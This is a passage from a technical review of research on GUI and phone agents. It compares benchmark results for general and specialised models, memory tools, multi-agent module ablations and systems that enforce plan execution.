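Models without GUI specialisation can still struggle in unfamiliar surroundings. Qwen3.8-27B completed 43.6% of the tasks built around less common apps but 12.7% of those on unusual versions of Linux and its desktop. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same on both kinds of task. All the models tested were general ones, so these results can't show whether specialised models fail differently.

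### ColorBench's scores for separate abilities

ColorBench tested both kinds of model, so it offers a more direct comparison. Song and colleagues sorted its subtask milestones into 15 abilities, such as searching, sharing, filtering and remembering. A model's score for an ability is

AC = milestones reached / subtasks of that type attempted.

The denominator leaves out subtasks that the model never reached because it had already failed. This avoids counting an earlier missed click as a memory failure, but each model is then scored on a different set of subtasks.

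| Model | Kind | Searching | Finding | Sharing | Filtering | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | general | 61.5% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | specialised | 57.9% | 62.7% | 88.5% | 11.1% | 0% |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | specialised | 43.2% | 35.9% | 35.7% | 0% | 0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | specialised | 30.3% | 37.9% | 7.7% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | general | 61.5% | 52.0% | 66.7% | 6.7% | 0% |
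| UI-TARS-72B | specialised | 68.5% | 63.3% | 85.0% | 22.2% | 28.6% |
| GLM-4.5V, with a grounder | general | 73.0% | 76.3% | 90.6% | 26.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | general | 62.9% | 68.8% | 86.5% | 35.0% | 50.0% |

Ten of the 13 models, both specialised and general, scored zero on memory. The exceptions are in the last three rows of the table. (The paper's text also credits the largest GUI-Owl with memory, but its table gives that model zero.) At 72B, the specialised UI-TARS scored above zero and the general Qwen2.5-VL did not, which is the opposite of what one would expect if fine-tuning usually damaged memory.

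These memory scores probably come from very few attempts. A score of 28.57% fits two successes in seven attempts, 45.45% fits five in eleven, and 50% could be one in two. A model with a true success rate of 30% on memory subtasks would score zero about a third of the time if it reached three of them, and 8% of the time if it reached seven. Scores for other rarely tested abilities can also be odd. For example, UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 100% on copying, though it finished no task that involved more than one app.

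The scores for searching are much more reliable, since the percentages imply around 120 attempts per model. UI-TARS-1.5-7B succeeded at 30% of its searches and Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 61%. Searching usually comes early in a task and takes only a few actions, so much of UI-TARS's poor result on ColorBench arose before planning or memory over many steps could matter. Unfamiliarity with Chinese apps, or an error in translating the model's commands, would explain this better than a particular weakness on long tasks.

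Song and colleagues also reviewed the runs by hand, and one example shows how planning and memory errors differ. The task was to search the social network Xiaohongshu for "AI Agent", share a post about a paper on memory management with a friend on WeChat, find the same paper on a research website, download it and send the friend the PDF. Some models stopped after sharing the post because they mistook the first part of the task for the whole. Others reached the research website but no longer had the paper's title, which had appeared on a screen several steps earlier. They hadn't kept it in their notes, so they got stuck in a loop. Most didn't notice that anything was wrong.

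### Knowing how an app works

Some failures that look like bad planning may happen because the model doesn't know the app. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests this knowledge separately with 3,483 questions about 292 apps. The questions mark the relevant control on the screenshot and offer a choice of answers, so the model doesn't have to locate anything or write a plan.

The test includes Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two specialised models built on it, so results can be compared before and after specialisation. Few studies of failure allow this comparison. The table shows the share of correct answers.

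| Question | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GUI-Owl-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does this control do? | 67.8% | 59.5% | 64.9% |
| What state is the interface in? | 53.2% | 49.5% | 60.1% |
| Which screen will follow this action? | 51.7% | 22.2% | 21.6% |
| Which type of action caused this change? | 50.6% | 59.1% | 55.4% |
| What is the right order of steps? | 48.9% | 55.3% | 39.8% |
| Is the task complete? | 16.2% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
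| All questions, including two other types | 45.2% | 44.3% | 40.7% |

Fine-tuning made UI-TARS better at questions about procedure and worse at questions about the interface. Both specialised models lost about 30 points at predicting the next screen. Shi and colleagues suspect that training made UI-TARS less able to follow the instructions in a structured question, so its lower scores may not mean that it lost knowledge of interfaces. The next-screen questions are especially unlike its usual work because the possible answers are screenshots.

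UI-TARS's gain at judging completion is also less impressive than it looks, because the base model scored below chance and UI-TARS only slightly above it. Guessing among the three possible answers (yes, no and unknown) would score about 33%. Larger general models did much better (62.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 69.5% for o3) but made the same kind of mistake. In one run, the task was to remove the Freeform app from a Mac's Dock. The run removed a different app, but o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged it a success.

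Repeated attempts may not help a model that lacks the knowledge a task requires. UI-TARS-1.5-7B failed some OSWorld tasks on all 32 attempts. Asked to add a note to a presentation, it kept inserting comments and text boxes instead of opening the notes pane from the View menu. Asked to turn comma-separated text into a table, it never chose the comma as the separator. It completed these tasks once the researchers gave it the missing information.

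General plans helped much less. Adding a plan written by o3 to each instruction raised UI-TARS's success rate on OSWorld from 24.8% to 30.8%, and plans written by people raised it to 28.2%. A plan may omit the detail the model lacks, and the model still has to find the controls and keep track of its progress.

Shi and colleagues go further and argue that knowledge is necessary for success. They turned 39 of the questions into real tasks for five general models, and no model completed a task whose question it had answered wrongly. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the models completed hardly any tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed them all, including those whose questions it had answered correctly, so its failures can't show what effect missing knowledge had.

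### Memory across apps

*MemGUI-Bench* (2026) tests memory on a larger scale than ColorBench. Most of its 128 phone tasks require the agent to carry information from one screen to another, and the average task takes 36 steps even without mistakes. In *UI-Copilot*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2026) combine results from MemGUI-Bench with their own runs. The table gives success on the first attempt.

| System | Kind | One app | Two apps | Three apps | All tasks |
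|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with memory tools | general | 14.3% | 1.8% | 0% | 3.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | specialised | 14.3% | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| UI-Venus-7B | specialised | 21.4% | 1.8% | 0% | 5.5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | specialised | 21.4% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| UI-Copilot-7B, with memory tools | specialised | 42.9% | 12.5% | 5.9% | 16.4% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | framework using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
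| M3A | framework using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 28.6% | 29.4% | 32.8% |

Apart from UI-Copilot, the 7B models finished between four and eight of the 128 tasks. That is too few to tell whether the specialised models are better than the general one, and all of them nearly always failed when a task involved a second app. The best framework did far better using a much larger general model, Gemini. But a large model is evidently not enough, because Mobile-Agent-E used the same Gemini model and did no better than GUI-Owl-7B. What a system keeps from earlier screens, and how it presents this to the model, appears to matter a great deal.

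UI-Copilot is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fine-tuned to work with a small text model, Qwen3-4B, as a helper. After each step, the main model writes a one-line summary of its progress, such as "I have finished sub-task A". Only these summaries and the actions stay in the history that it reads at every step. Its full reasoning, with details such as "The stock price is 45 dollars", goes into a separate file.

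When the main model needs an old detail, it calls the helper as a "Retriever". The helper reads the file, the task and the summaries, and sends back the relevant facts. The main model can also call the helper as a "Calculator". The helper then writes a short program, and the system returns the result. In one form-filling task, the model called the Retriever at steps 5, 12 and 18 and completed the form at step 23. On the research-paper task from ColorBench, such a system could look up the title instead of keeping it in its context, if it had recorded the title earlier.

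Lu and colleagues removed parts of the system and tested it on 55 of the MemGUI-Bench tasks and 60 from AndroidWorld.

| Version | MemGUI-Bench subset | AndroidWorld subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning in the history, no tools | 10.9% | 58.3% |
| Summaries in the history, no tools | 10.9% | 65.0% |
| Summaries and one tool | 20.0% or 21.8% | 66.7% or 67.3% |
| Summaries and both tools | 36.4% | 66.7% |

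Shortening the history helped a little on AndroidWorld, where agents mostly need to keep track of their progress. It made no difference on the memory tasks, because a summary doesn't restore details the agent has forgotten, such as a price. On those tasks, each tool alone raised the number completed from 6 to 11 or 12, and the two together raised it to 20. This subset of tasks is easier than the whole benchmark, on which the full system scored 16.4%.

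The model needed training to use the tools well. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B finished only 3.9% of the 128 tasks, even with access to tools. UI-Copilot's higher score therefore depends on fine-tuning, which here improved performance on long tasks. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on recordings with added examples of when to call each tool, then used RL to train its choice of tools and its actions separately. This kind of training teaches a model to manage information as well as carry out actions on screen.

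In one part of the ablation, however, the fine-tuned model did worse than the original. The researchers tried different models as the helper, which reads text and writes short programs but does no clicking. The system completed 30.9% of the memory tasks with the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B as helper and 23.6% with UI-Copilot, the fine-tuned version of the same model. GUI training may have caused forgetting, weakening the model's general skill with text, but the difference is only four tasks out of 55, and on AndroidWorld it was a single task. The text-only Qwen3-4B did better than either, at 36.4%, so a system can avoid the loss by giving this work to a separate general model.

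## Experiments that split the work among several modules

UI-Copilot gives one job, looking up old details, to a separate text model. Multi-agent frameworks divide planning, acting, remembering and checking among several modules, each a model with its own instructions. If fine-tuning leaves a model able to operate apps but unable to manage long tasks, the other modules might make up for this. Researchers can test this by adding or removing modules while keeping the underlying model the same.

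### What passes between the modules

In the dental-appointment task, a planner would read the request and the current screen and write a subtask, such as "find the dentist's email". An executor would turn the subtask into clicks. A memory keeper would record "Thursday, 14:30, not yet in the calendar", and a reflector would compare the screens before and after the executor pressed Save and report whether anything had changed.

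The modules exchange mostly text. Each one therefore processes less input than a single model given the whole history, but it lacks any information the others leave out. For example, if the memory keeper omits a time, the executor can't enter it.

One model can play all the roles. In *Towards Scalable Lightweight GUI Agents via Multi-role Orchestration*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to act as an observer that describes the screen, a planner that lists subtasks and advice, an allocator that uses both to choose one action, and an executor that turns the action into a command. They had noticed that small models do these jobs reliably one at a time but struggle to do them all at once.

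Developers also use modules because single models transfer poorly. According to *ColorAgent* (2025), which describes a phone agent, this is partly because a single GUI model cannot bring in outside knowledge or learn from its past runs.

### ColorBench's module ablation

Song and colleagues built a simple system with planning, reflection and memory modules and tested it on all 175 ColorBench tasks. They used the general model Qwen2.5-VL and GUI-Owl, a specialised model built on Qwen2.5-VL, both at 32B. The brackets show the number of single-app tasks completed plus the number of multi-app tasks completed, calculated from the published percentages.

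| Modules | Qwen2.5-VL, SR | Tasks finished | CR | GUI-Owl, SR | Tasks finished | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 30 (18 + 12) | 32.5% | 28.6% | 50 (27 + 23) | 42.8% |
| Planning | 24.0% | 42 (24 + 18) | 40.1% | 28.0% | 49 (26 + 23) | 47.6% |
| Reflection | 25.1% | 44 (28 + 16) | 39.9% | 31.4% | 55 (28 + 27) | 48.5% |
| Memory | 24.0% | 42 (23 + 19) | 40.5% | 30.3% | 53 (27 + 26) | 46.3% |
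| Planning and reflection | 26.3% | 46 (26 + 20) | 44.2% | 30.9% | 54 (31 + 23) | 47.8% |
| All three | 29.1% | 51 (30 + 21) | 46.6% | 31.4% | 55 (32 + 23) | 48.7% |

With all three modules, Qwen2.5-VL finished 21 more tasks, which is very unlikely to be luck. Even if the versions with and without modules had finished entirely different tasks, chance would produce a difference that large less than 3% of the time. GUI-Owl finished only five more tasks with all three modules, and gained as many with reflection alone. Even in the most favourable case, with five tasks gained and none lost, chance would produce a difference of that size about one time in 16.

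In the table, planning, reflection and memory each added 12 to 14 tasks to Qwen2.5-VL's total, and a difference of two tasks is too small to rank the modules. Their effects clearly overlap, because the separate gains add up to 38 tasks but the full system gained only 21. Song and colleagues credit part of the improvement to enforced execution of the plan, but they did not test the system without it.

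The full system did not help GUI-Owl finish more tasks that span several apps, where planning and memory should matter most. GUI-Owl finished 23 of these tasks without modules, 27 with reflection alone and 23 with all the modules. Its completion rate on them rose from 39.3% without modules to 46.3% with reflection alone, then fell to 44.8% and 43.4% as more modules were added.

Song and colleagues attribute such reversals to an imbalance between modules, in which "weaker modules can inhibit stronger ones". In their account, a poor plan gives the executor misleading text, the system makes less use of good information from another module, and errors build up until it fails at tasks it could do before. This is plausible, but a drop of four tasks could easily be chance. The ablation also doesn't measure how good each module is or replace a weak one with a stronger one, which would test the explanation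 directly.

### Whether modules replace what fine-tuning adds

Qwen2.5-VL finished 30 tasks on its own and 51 with all three modules. GUI-Owl, its fine-tuned version, finished 50 without any modules, so fine-tuning added about as many tasks as the modules did. Using both should have added about 40 tasks if they corrected different faults, but it added 25. Modules and fine-tuning therefore seem to solve largely the same tasks.

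One possible reason is that GUI-Owl had already learned during training to plan and check its work, so the modules had less to restore. It may also have failed the remaining tasks for reasons that no module addresses. In ColorBench's scores for separate abilities, GUI-Owl-32B never succeeded in saving anything and filtered search results correctly only 31% of the time. A third possibility is that the fine-tuned model was worse than the general one at writing plans and reviewing its own actions.

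It is therefore unclear whether the general model gained more because it had not been specialised. The evidence comes from one pair of models, and the difference between their gains is of borderline statistical significance. If each system also failed ten tasks that it had finished before, the 16-task difference would be about two standard errors.

### A list of sub-goals written in advance

A planning module can fail because its plans are bad or because the executor can't carry them out. Tran and colleagues tested the plan separately in AnyAppBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a list of sub-goals for each phone task from the instruction alone, and five small agents attempted the tasks with and without the list, giving 5,165 matched pairs of runs.

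Success rose from 37.8% to 40.9% in text messages, files, maps, contacts and clocks, the 3.2-point gain mentioned earlier (95% interval 0.3 to 6.1). It fell from 18.3% to 14.8% in to-do lists, notes, finance, music and calendars, the 3.5-point loss (2.0 to 5.0). Across both groups, 402 failures became successes with the list, and 431 successes became failures.

In the five categories where the list helped, success rose by 6.2 points in AndroidWorld's apps and by 2.3 points in the new ones. The gap between them therefore grew from 14.9 to 18.8 points, though the interval for that change runs from −4.4 to 13.1. In the other five categories, the gap narrowed, but only because success fell more in AndroidWorld's apps than in the new ones.

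The same list raised success from 48% to 70% in Google Contacts but lowered it from 35% to 20% in Simple Contacts Pro SE.

This test is also evidence against the idea that planning help mainly benefits models without specialised training. Qwen3-VL-8B, the only general model among the five, lost 10.7 points in the categories where the list lowered scores, while the specialised models lost between 0.9 and 3.1. Only UI-Venus-7B, a specialised model, clearly gained, by 9.6 points in the other categories.

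AnyAppBench also includes a complete framework, Mobile-Agent-v3, which adds planning, memory and reflection to a model. Tran and colleagues don't name that model. The paper that introduced Mobile-Agent-v3 also introduced GUI-Owl, so GUI-Owl-7B is a possible comparison, but the framework may have used a larger version of GUI-Owl.

| System | Familiar task, familiar app | Familiar task, new app | New task, familiar app | New task, new app |
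|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 48.9% | 34.5% | 34.2% | 27.7% |
| GUI-Owl-7B alone | 31.6% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.7% |

If GUI-Owl-7B was the underlying model, the framework added 11 to 17 points, including 11 on new tasks in new apps. If it was GUI-Owl-32B, some or all of the difference comes from the larger model. Either way, the framework still lost a quarter of its score when the app changed, averaged over familiar and new tasks, compared with 30–32% for the groups of single models.

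### Training a coordinator and a state tracker

The modules in ColorBench and the sub-goal lists in AnyAppBench came from models not trained for those roles. In *Training High-Level Schedulers with Execution-Feedback Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon GUI Automation*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained the planning and memory modules and left the executor unchanged. They call the system CES, for Coordinator, Executor and State Tracker.

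In the first test, three GUI agents had to pick the earlier of two screenshots from the same task. They were accurate when the screenshots came from neighbouring steps but did much worse as the steps got further apart. A task often returns to the same screen, such as the home screen, so a screenshot may not show how much of the task is done.

CES keeps that information in a written summary. At step *t*, the three modules work in turn:

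*l*ₜ = Coordinator(*q*, *m*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ)

*u*ₜ = Executor(*l*ₜ, *s*ₜ)

*m*ₜ = State Tracker(*q*, *m*ₜ₋₁, *u*ₜ)

Here *q* is the user's request, *s*ₜ the screenshot, *l*ₜ an instruction for a single action, *u*ₜ the executor's reasoning and action, and *m*ₜ the updated summary. In one run, the executor copied a meeting link in Zoom and then opened Tumblr. The summary included that the link had been copied for sharing, and the coordinator used this to decide what to do in the new app. The state tracker doesn't receive screenshots, so if a click misses, it may record the action as done, and the coordinator has to detect the mistake from the next screenshot.

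It is hard to score a plan or a summary directly, so Deng and colleagues scored the action that followed from it. They started with SFT, to teach each module its role and output format, and continued with RL. The reward was

R = 0.1 × format + 0.9 × (0.2 × action type + 0.8 × action details),

where each term is 1 if correct and 0 if not. An instruction that leads the executor to click the right button earns 1. One that leads to a click in the wrong place earns 0.28, and one that leads to typing when a click was needed earns only 0.1 for its format. The coordinator, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained first and received correct summaries from the dataset. The researchers then froze it and trained the state tracker, a 4B text model, to write summaries that led the coordinator and executor to the right action.

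CES was tested with four specialised executors. The table gives the share of steps that match those in recorded phone tasks. These tasks average 12.8 steps in AMEX and 15.3 in GUI-Odyssey. "Prompted" means the executor's own model played all three roles without further training.

| Executor | AMEX, alone | AMEX, prompted | AMEX, CES | GUI-Odyssey, alone | GUI-Odyssey, prompted | GUI-Odyssey, CES |
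|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-R1-3B | 35.8% | 29.1% | 43.4% | 32.5% | 14.4% | 38.0% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 43.7% | – | 48.5% | 38.8% | – | 53.7% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 40.5% | 44.9% | 47.2% | 35.8% | 37.5% | 46.7% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 43.2% | 56.3% | 52.1% | 39.6% | 53.9% | 56.8% |

CES improved every executor on both datasets, by 5 to 9 points on AMEX and 6 to 17 on GUI-Odyssey. The AMEX figures are probably the better guide to new tasks, because the RL examples came from GUI-Odyssey's training set. Deng and colleagues call the metric a success rate, but it counts steps, so it doesn't show how many whole tasks CES would finish.

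GUI-Owl-32B gained 13 and 14 points from playing the three roles itself, without training for them. In ColorBench, the same model gained less than 3 points from prompted modules. A specialised model can therefore benefit a lot from modules, and the small gain in ColorBench may be due more to that system or those tasks than to specialisation.

CES uses a 7B coordinator and a 4B state tracker to direct a 32B executor, which could have done the planning itself. On AMEX, CES scored 4 points lower with these two trained modules than with GUI-Owl-32B in the same roles. This result fits Song and colleagues' account of weak modules limiting strong ones better than their own ablation does. On GUI-Odyssey, where the small modules had been trained on similar tasks, CES scored 3 points higher with them than with GUI-Owl-32B.

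UI-R1-3B got worse when it played all three roles. On GUI-Odyssey, its click accuracy rose from 34.5% to 53.1%, but its accuracy in choosing the type of action fell from 52.2% to 25.8%. Deng and colleagues argue that small models can't learn planning and execution together because the two compete during training. That could be true, but the experiment doesn't include a 3B model without GUI training, which might be just as bad at these roles.

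They also removed parts of CES, with GUI-R1-7B as the executor.

| Version | AMEX | GUI-Odyssey |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-7B alone | 43.7% | 38.8% |
| Full CES | 48.5% | 53.7% |
| Without the coordinator | 33.3% | 39.2% |
| Without the state tracker | 42.1% | 42.5% |
| With SFT but no RL | 36.5% | 42.9% |

Removing the coordinator lowered performance the most on both datasets. On AMEX, every incomplete version did worse than the executor alone, including the one that had both the coordinator and the memory keeper but no RL. The modules helped on AMEX only after RL that rewarded them for the executor's correct actions.

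A much stronger general model was not a reliable substitute for that training. With GPT-5 as coordinator and state tracker, GUI-R1-7B improved from 38.8% to 42.5% on GUI-Odyssey but fell from 43.7% to 35.8% on AMEX. GPT-5 had not learned which instructions this executor could follow, though it surely plans better than a 7B model in most respects.

CES reduced errors from losing track of the task state from 14% to 2% and planning errors from 12% to 4%, according to an analysis of failures. Errors in reading the screen hardly changed, as expected, since the executor was unchanged.

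### A manager that runs subtasks in parallel

CES does one action at a time, whereas the system in *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) can run several subtasks at once, each on its own virtual computer. A manager model divides the task into a graph that shows which subtasks need the results of others, and each subtask can start once the results it needs are ready. To put information about five restaurants into a spreadsheet, for example, the manager creates five separate lookups and a sixth subtask that waits for their results.

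After each subtask, the manager receives the worker's report and latest screenshots. It can then add, rewrite or cancel other subtasks and choose which files to pass on. In one task, a worker tried to change a document's font to Times New Roman and found that the font was not installed. The manager added a subtask to install the font and retry the change.

The main experiments used the general model Qwen3.6-27B for up to four workers at once. The manager was either the same model or the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. Times are medians per task.

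| Benchmark | Single agent | Qwen as manager | Opus as manager | Manager's cost per task (Opus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 43.8%, 27 min | 44.9%, 14 min | 48.5%, 21 min | $0.21 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 52.2%, 19 min | 52.4%, 24 min | 55.6%, 34 min | $0.38 |
| WebTailBench-v2 | 20.8%, 39 min | 23.8%, 61 min | 29.5%, 55 min | $0.46 |
| Odysseys | 8.5%, 162 min | 32.0%, 116 min | 34.0%, 110 min | $0.90 |

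With Qwen as manager, and so without a stronger model, dividing the work added about a point or less on OSWorld and Online-Mind2Web, so most of the gain there came from Opus. On Odysseys, a set of 200 long web tasks, dividing the work added 23.5 points, and Opus added only two more. Many Odysseys tasks consist of separate searches and a final step that combines the results, such as comparing flights and hotels for a trip.

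Some of the Odysseys gain may come from four workers being able to do much more than one agent in the same time. The single agent's median run took 162 minutes, so if the three-hour limit on multi-agent runs also applied to it, many of its runs may have ended unfinished. But when Koh and colleagues compared the systems at equal numbers of worker actions, the single agent's success levelled off earlier, so extra actions alone don't explain the gap.

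Running workers in parallel mostly saves time. On an easy part of Odysseys, raising the limit from one worker to four cut the median time from 25.4 to 7.9 minutes, not counting the models' computing time. The success rate rose from 53.3% to 60.4%.

Revising the plan during a task seems to matter much more than having one at the start. On 36 OSWorld tasks with a small 4B worker model, the success rate was 25.0% without planning and 27.8% with a fixed initial plan, a difference of one task. It rose to 47.2% when the manager could make up to five changes to the plan, and to 58.3% with up to ten. This may help explain why AnyAppBench's sub-goals had so little effect, since Gemini wrote them before the run, without feedback from it.

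However, these 36 tasks exaggerate the system's benefits, so the ranking of the results is more trustworthy than the size of the differences between them. With Opus as manager, Qwen3.6-27B improved from 47.2% to 66.7% on these tasks, but it gained less than 5 points on the whole of OSWorld.

The dollar costs in the table cover only the manager, because the researchers ran the workers on their own hardware. Each multi-agent task also needed 64 GB of memory and 16 processors for its virtual computers, four times as much as a single-agent task.

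### When extra agents cost more than they add

On Online-Mind2Web, the Opus-managed system gained 3.4 points but took almost twice as long. Koh and colleagues explain that the steps in most of these tasks have to be done in order, so little can run in parallel and the manager's calls add time. They suggest that future systems should learn when a single agent is enough.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about which tasks benefit in *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, which tested a planner with up to five parallel workers on 233 desktop tasks. The system completed 46.4% of them, 12.9 percentage points more than the best single agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and used less than half as many tokens. Splitting the work can therefore reduce token use, perhaps because each worker reads a much shorter history. But the researchers designed the benchmark for parallel work, and the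 two systems used different models. Opportunities for parallel work depended mainly on how the subtasks relied on each other, not on the type of app. Mistakes by individual workers were the largest group of failures.

Clearer evidence that dividing a sequential task can hurt performance comes from outside computer use. *MiroFlow* (2026), which describes a research agent, reports that several agents did better than one on two benchmarks, but a single agent did better on GAIA, whose tasks are strongly sequential. In one GAIA run, an agent misread a low-resolution image, and the next agent accepted the wrong result because it lacked the details needed to check it, which a single agent would still have had.

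*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a larger comparison of agent designs, shows the same pattern. Systems of several agents used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the comparison's results by type of task. Several agents did 39% to 70% worse than one on strictly sequential planning, while a centrally managed team did 81% better on financial analysis that could be divided. These tests didn't involve operating apps, so the figures may not apply to phone tasks, but a task such as finding an address and then sending it to a friend is also sequential.

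Reflection also has drawbacks. *UIAnchor* (2026), which presents another phone agent, notes that reflectors can make false judgments and slow a system down by reading the screen and planning again. A reflector based on the same model as the executor may also make the same mistakes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, points out that a critic is not an independent check if it sees the same misleading information as the executor.

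The review also cites a study in which single agents matched or beat several multi-agent designs on reasoning tasks with the same reasoning-token budget. ColorBench's ablation doesn't control for token use. A system with planning and reflection modules calls its model more often than a single agent does, and a single agent might also finish more tasks with the extra computation. Koh and colleagues made a stricter comparison by giving a single agent up to eight attempts at each of the 36 OSWorld tasks, stopping when the benchmark's checker reported success. The managed system still did better with up to 200 actions in total and no access to the checker.

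## Systems that force each step of the plan to be carried out

A model given a plan in its prompt may still skip an item, lose its place or stop early, as the agents in AnyAppBench could with their sub-goal lists. Under enforced execution, ordinary code keeps the task open until every item has passed a check. ColorBench's module ablation didn't isolate the effect of enforcement, but other developers have since removed parts of similar systems one at a time, and their results give some idea of what enforcement adds.

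### Sending the cheapest of three prices

ColorBench's task of sending a friend the cheapest set meal from Meituan, Dazhong Dianping or TikTok shows what enforcement could do. When Song and colleagues ran the task on a physical phone, the agent stopped after Meituan. An enforced version could work like this:

1. The code starts with the names of the three apps and an empty price for each.
2. For each app, it asks the model to find the meal, and stores the price once a check confirms it.
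3. When all three prices are in place, the code picks the lowest.
4. It asks the model to send that offer, and ends the task once a check finds the message in the chat.

Suppose the prices on Meituan, Dianping and TikTok are 128, 119 and 135 yuan. If the model marks the task as finished after Meituan, two prices are still missing, so the code sends it on to Dianping. By the time the model reaches TikTok, the Meituan page may have dropped out of its context, but the code has stored the price. The code also compares the prices, so the model can't make a mistake in the comparison.

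Forcing a model to carry out every step does harm when the plan is wrong. If the restaurant doesn't sell the meal on TikTok, the model can't find the third price and keeps searching until it runs out of steps. An agent free to depart from the plan might instead compare the two prices it has and report that the third is missing.

A faulty check can do as much damage. If the 119 yuan offer on Dianping is a meal for one, and the check only confirms that a price is on the screen, the code will make the model send the wrong offer. If the chat loads slowly, the last check may miss a message that was already sent, and the friend will receive it twice.

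### A program with variables and loops

AgentProg, the phone agent by Tian and colleagues, follows a program that Gemini 2.5 Pro writes, mostly in plain language, before the task starts. One instruction might be to open a note and record its items as {task_list}, and the next to go through {task_list} one item at a time.

The system then alternates between two kinds of model call. In one, the model turns the current line into a few commands, such as opening an app or typing text, and the system runs them. In the other, the model selects the next line. The software removes the history of finished loop rounds from the model's input but keeps the variables. When a loop returns to a line, the software restores the record of what happened there before.

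Another part, the "global belief state", records what the agent expects to be true of the phone, for example that a contact form has the name filled in. If the app crashes to the home screen, the phone no longer matches this expectation, so the agent goes back to restore the form instead of looking for a Save button.

AgentProg only partly enforces its program, because the model chooses which line to run next. In the price task, the variables would keep the 128 yuan price, but the model could still leave the loop after Meituan.

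Tian and colleagues removed three parts in turn and tested the results on AndroidWorld and on their 19 longer tasks, called AW-Extend.

| System | AndroidWorld | AW-Extend |
|---|---|---|
| Full AgentProg | 78.0% | 68.4% |
| Without declared variables | 64.2% | 50.0% |
| Without pruning of the history | 61.6% | 39.5% |
| Without the belief state | 53.9% | 35.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 alone | 64.2% | 36.8% |
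| M3A with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.7% | 28.9% |

Every removal lowered performance more on the longer tasks, as one would expect if these parts help an agent keep track of its work. But there are only 19 tasks, so the 18-point drop from removing variables amounts to three or four of them. No version removes only the program, so the table doesn't show the effect of following one.

The belief state seems to matter most. AgentProg uses UI-TARS-1.5 to locate controls, but without the belief state it did worse than UI-TARS-1.5 alone on AndroidWorld and no better on the long tasks. A program may be of little use to an agent that is wrong about the state of the phone. M3A used the same planner as AgentProg and finished less than half as many of the long tasks, but it also located controls differently, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the program alone.

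AgentProg is slower than UI-TARS and Mobile-Agent-v3. On long tasks that all three completed, it took about 44 minutes per task, compared with 27 for Mobile-Agent-v3 and 5 for UI-TARS. It also generated about 180,000 tokens per task, while UI-TARS generated 3,000. Its successful runs were slightly shorter than those of UI-TARS (38 steps compared with 44), but each step needs two model calls instead of one. Tian and colleagues argue that people will leave long tasks running in the background and care more about accuracy than speed.

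Of the programs written for AndroidWorld, 2.5% contained errors that the agent couldn't recover from. The share with any error must be higher, because some faulty programs still led to success. In one task, the agent had to move through a maze, but the program was written for an empty grid, with steps to go down as far as possible and then right. When a move to the right had no effect, the mismatch showed up in the belief state, and the agent found another route. Code that strictly enforced the program would have kept trying to move right into the wall.

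### A state machine that sends work back

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Lybic*, give the code more authority. Their desktop system is a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and uses a lookup table to choose the next. A task goes through it as follows:

1. A manager model splits the request into subtasks, notes which depend on others and assigns each to a worker. One worker operates the GUI, one writes scripts and one analyses information that the others have saved.
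2. The worker proposes an action, the system carries it out, and the worker proposes another.
3. When the worker reports that its subtask is done, the table routes the work to an evaluator. A pass leads to the next subtask and a failure leads to a new plan.
4. The evaluator also steps in every five steps and when a worker keeps repeating an action. If a subtask takes more than 15 actions, the manager has to plan again.
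5. After the last subtask, the evaluator compares the result with the original request and can reopen the task.

In the price task, a worker that stopped after Meituan would not end the run, because the other subtasks would still be open. The worker could also save each price for the analyst to compare. But the manager might leave TikTok out of the plan, and the evaluator might accept the wrong meal. The code guarantees that a check takes place, but the result depends on the judgement of o3, the model that fills all these roles.

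Agentic Lybic finished 57.1% of OSWorld tasks within 50 steps, using UI-TARS as its grounder, the model that places clicks. o3 alone finished 17.2%. Most of the gain probably comes from the grounder, since o3 with a different one, Jedi-7B, already reached 50.7%. The remaining six points combine the effects of the state machine, the ability to run scripts and the change of grounder, and the paper has no ablation to separate them.

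The results on tasks involving several apps, where enforcement should help most, are discouraging. Agentic Lybic finished 35.6% of these 93 tasks, about the same as o3 with Jedi-7B (35.0%). CoAct-1, another framework built on o3, finished 42.4%, about six more tasks than Agentic Lybic, though the difference could be chance. Yet Guo, Zhu and colleagues criticise systems like CoAct-1 for handing out subtasks without enough oversight. They also say that their own system, Agentic Lybic, needs fewer steps, but they don't publish a comparison of steps or model calls.

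### A harness around one fixed model

In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, Huawei's openJiuwen team (2026) left the order of the steps to a single model, Claude Opus 5. The team used the harness, the software that controls what the model sees and which of its actions go through, to enforce the steps.

In a read-only pass before the task starts, the model inspects the files and apps named in the task, loads notes on the software, writes a briefing and decides whether the task is possible. It can end the task at this point only if it gives a reason and evidence.

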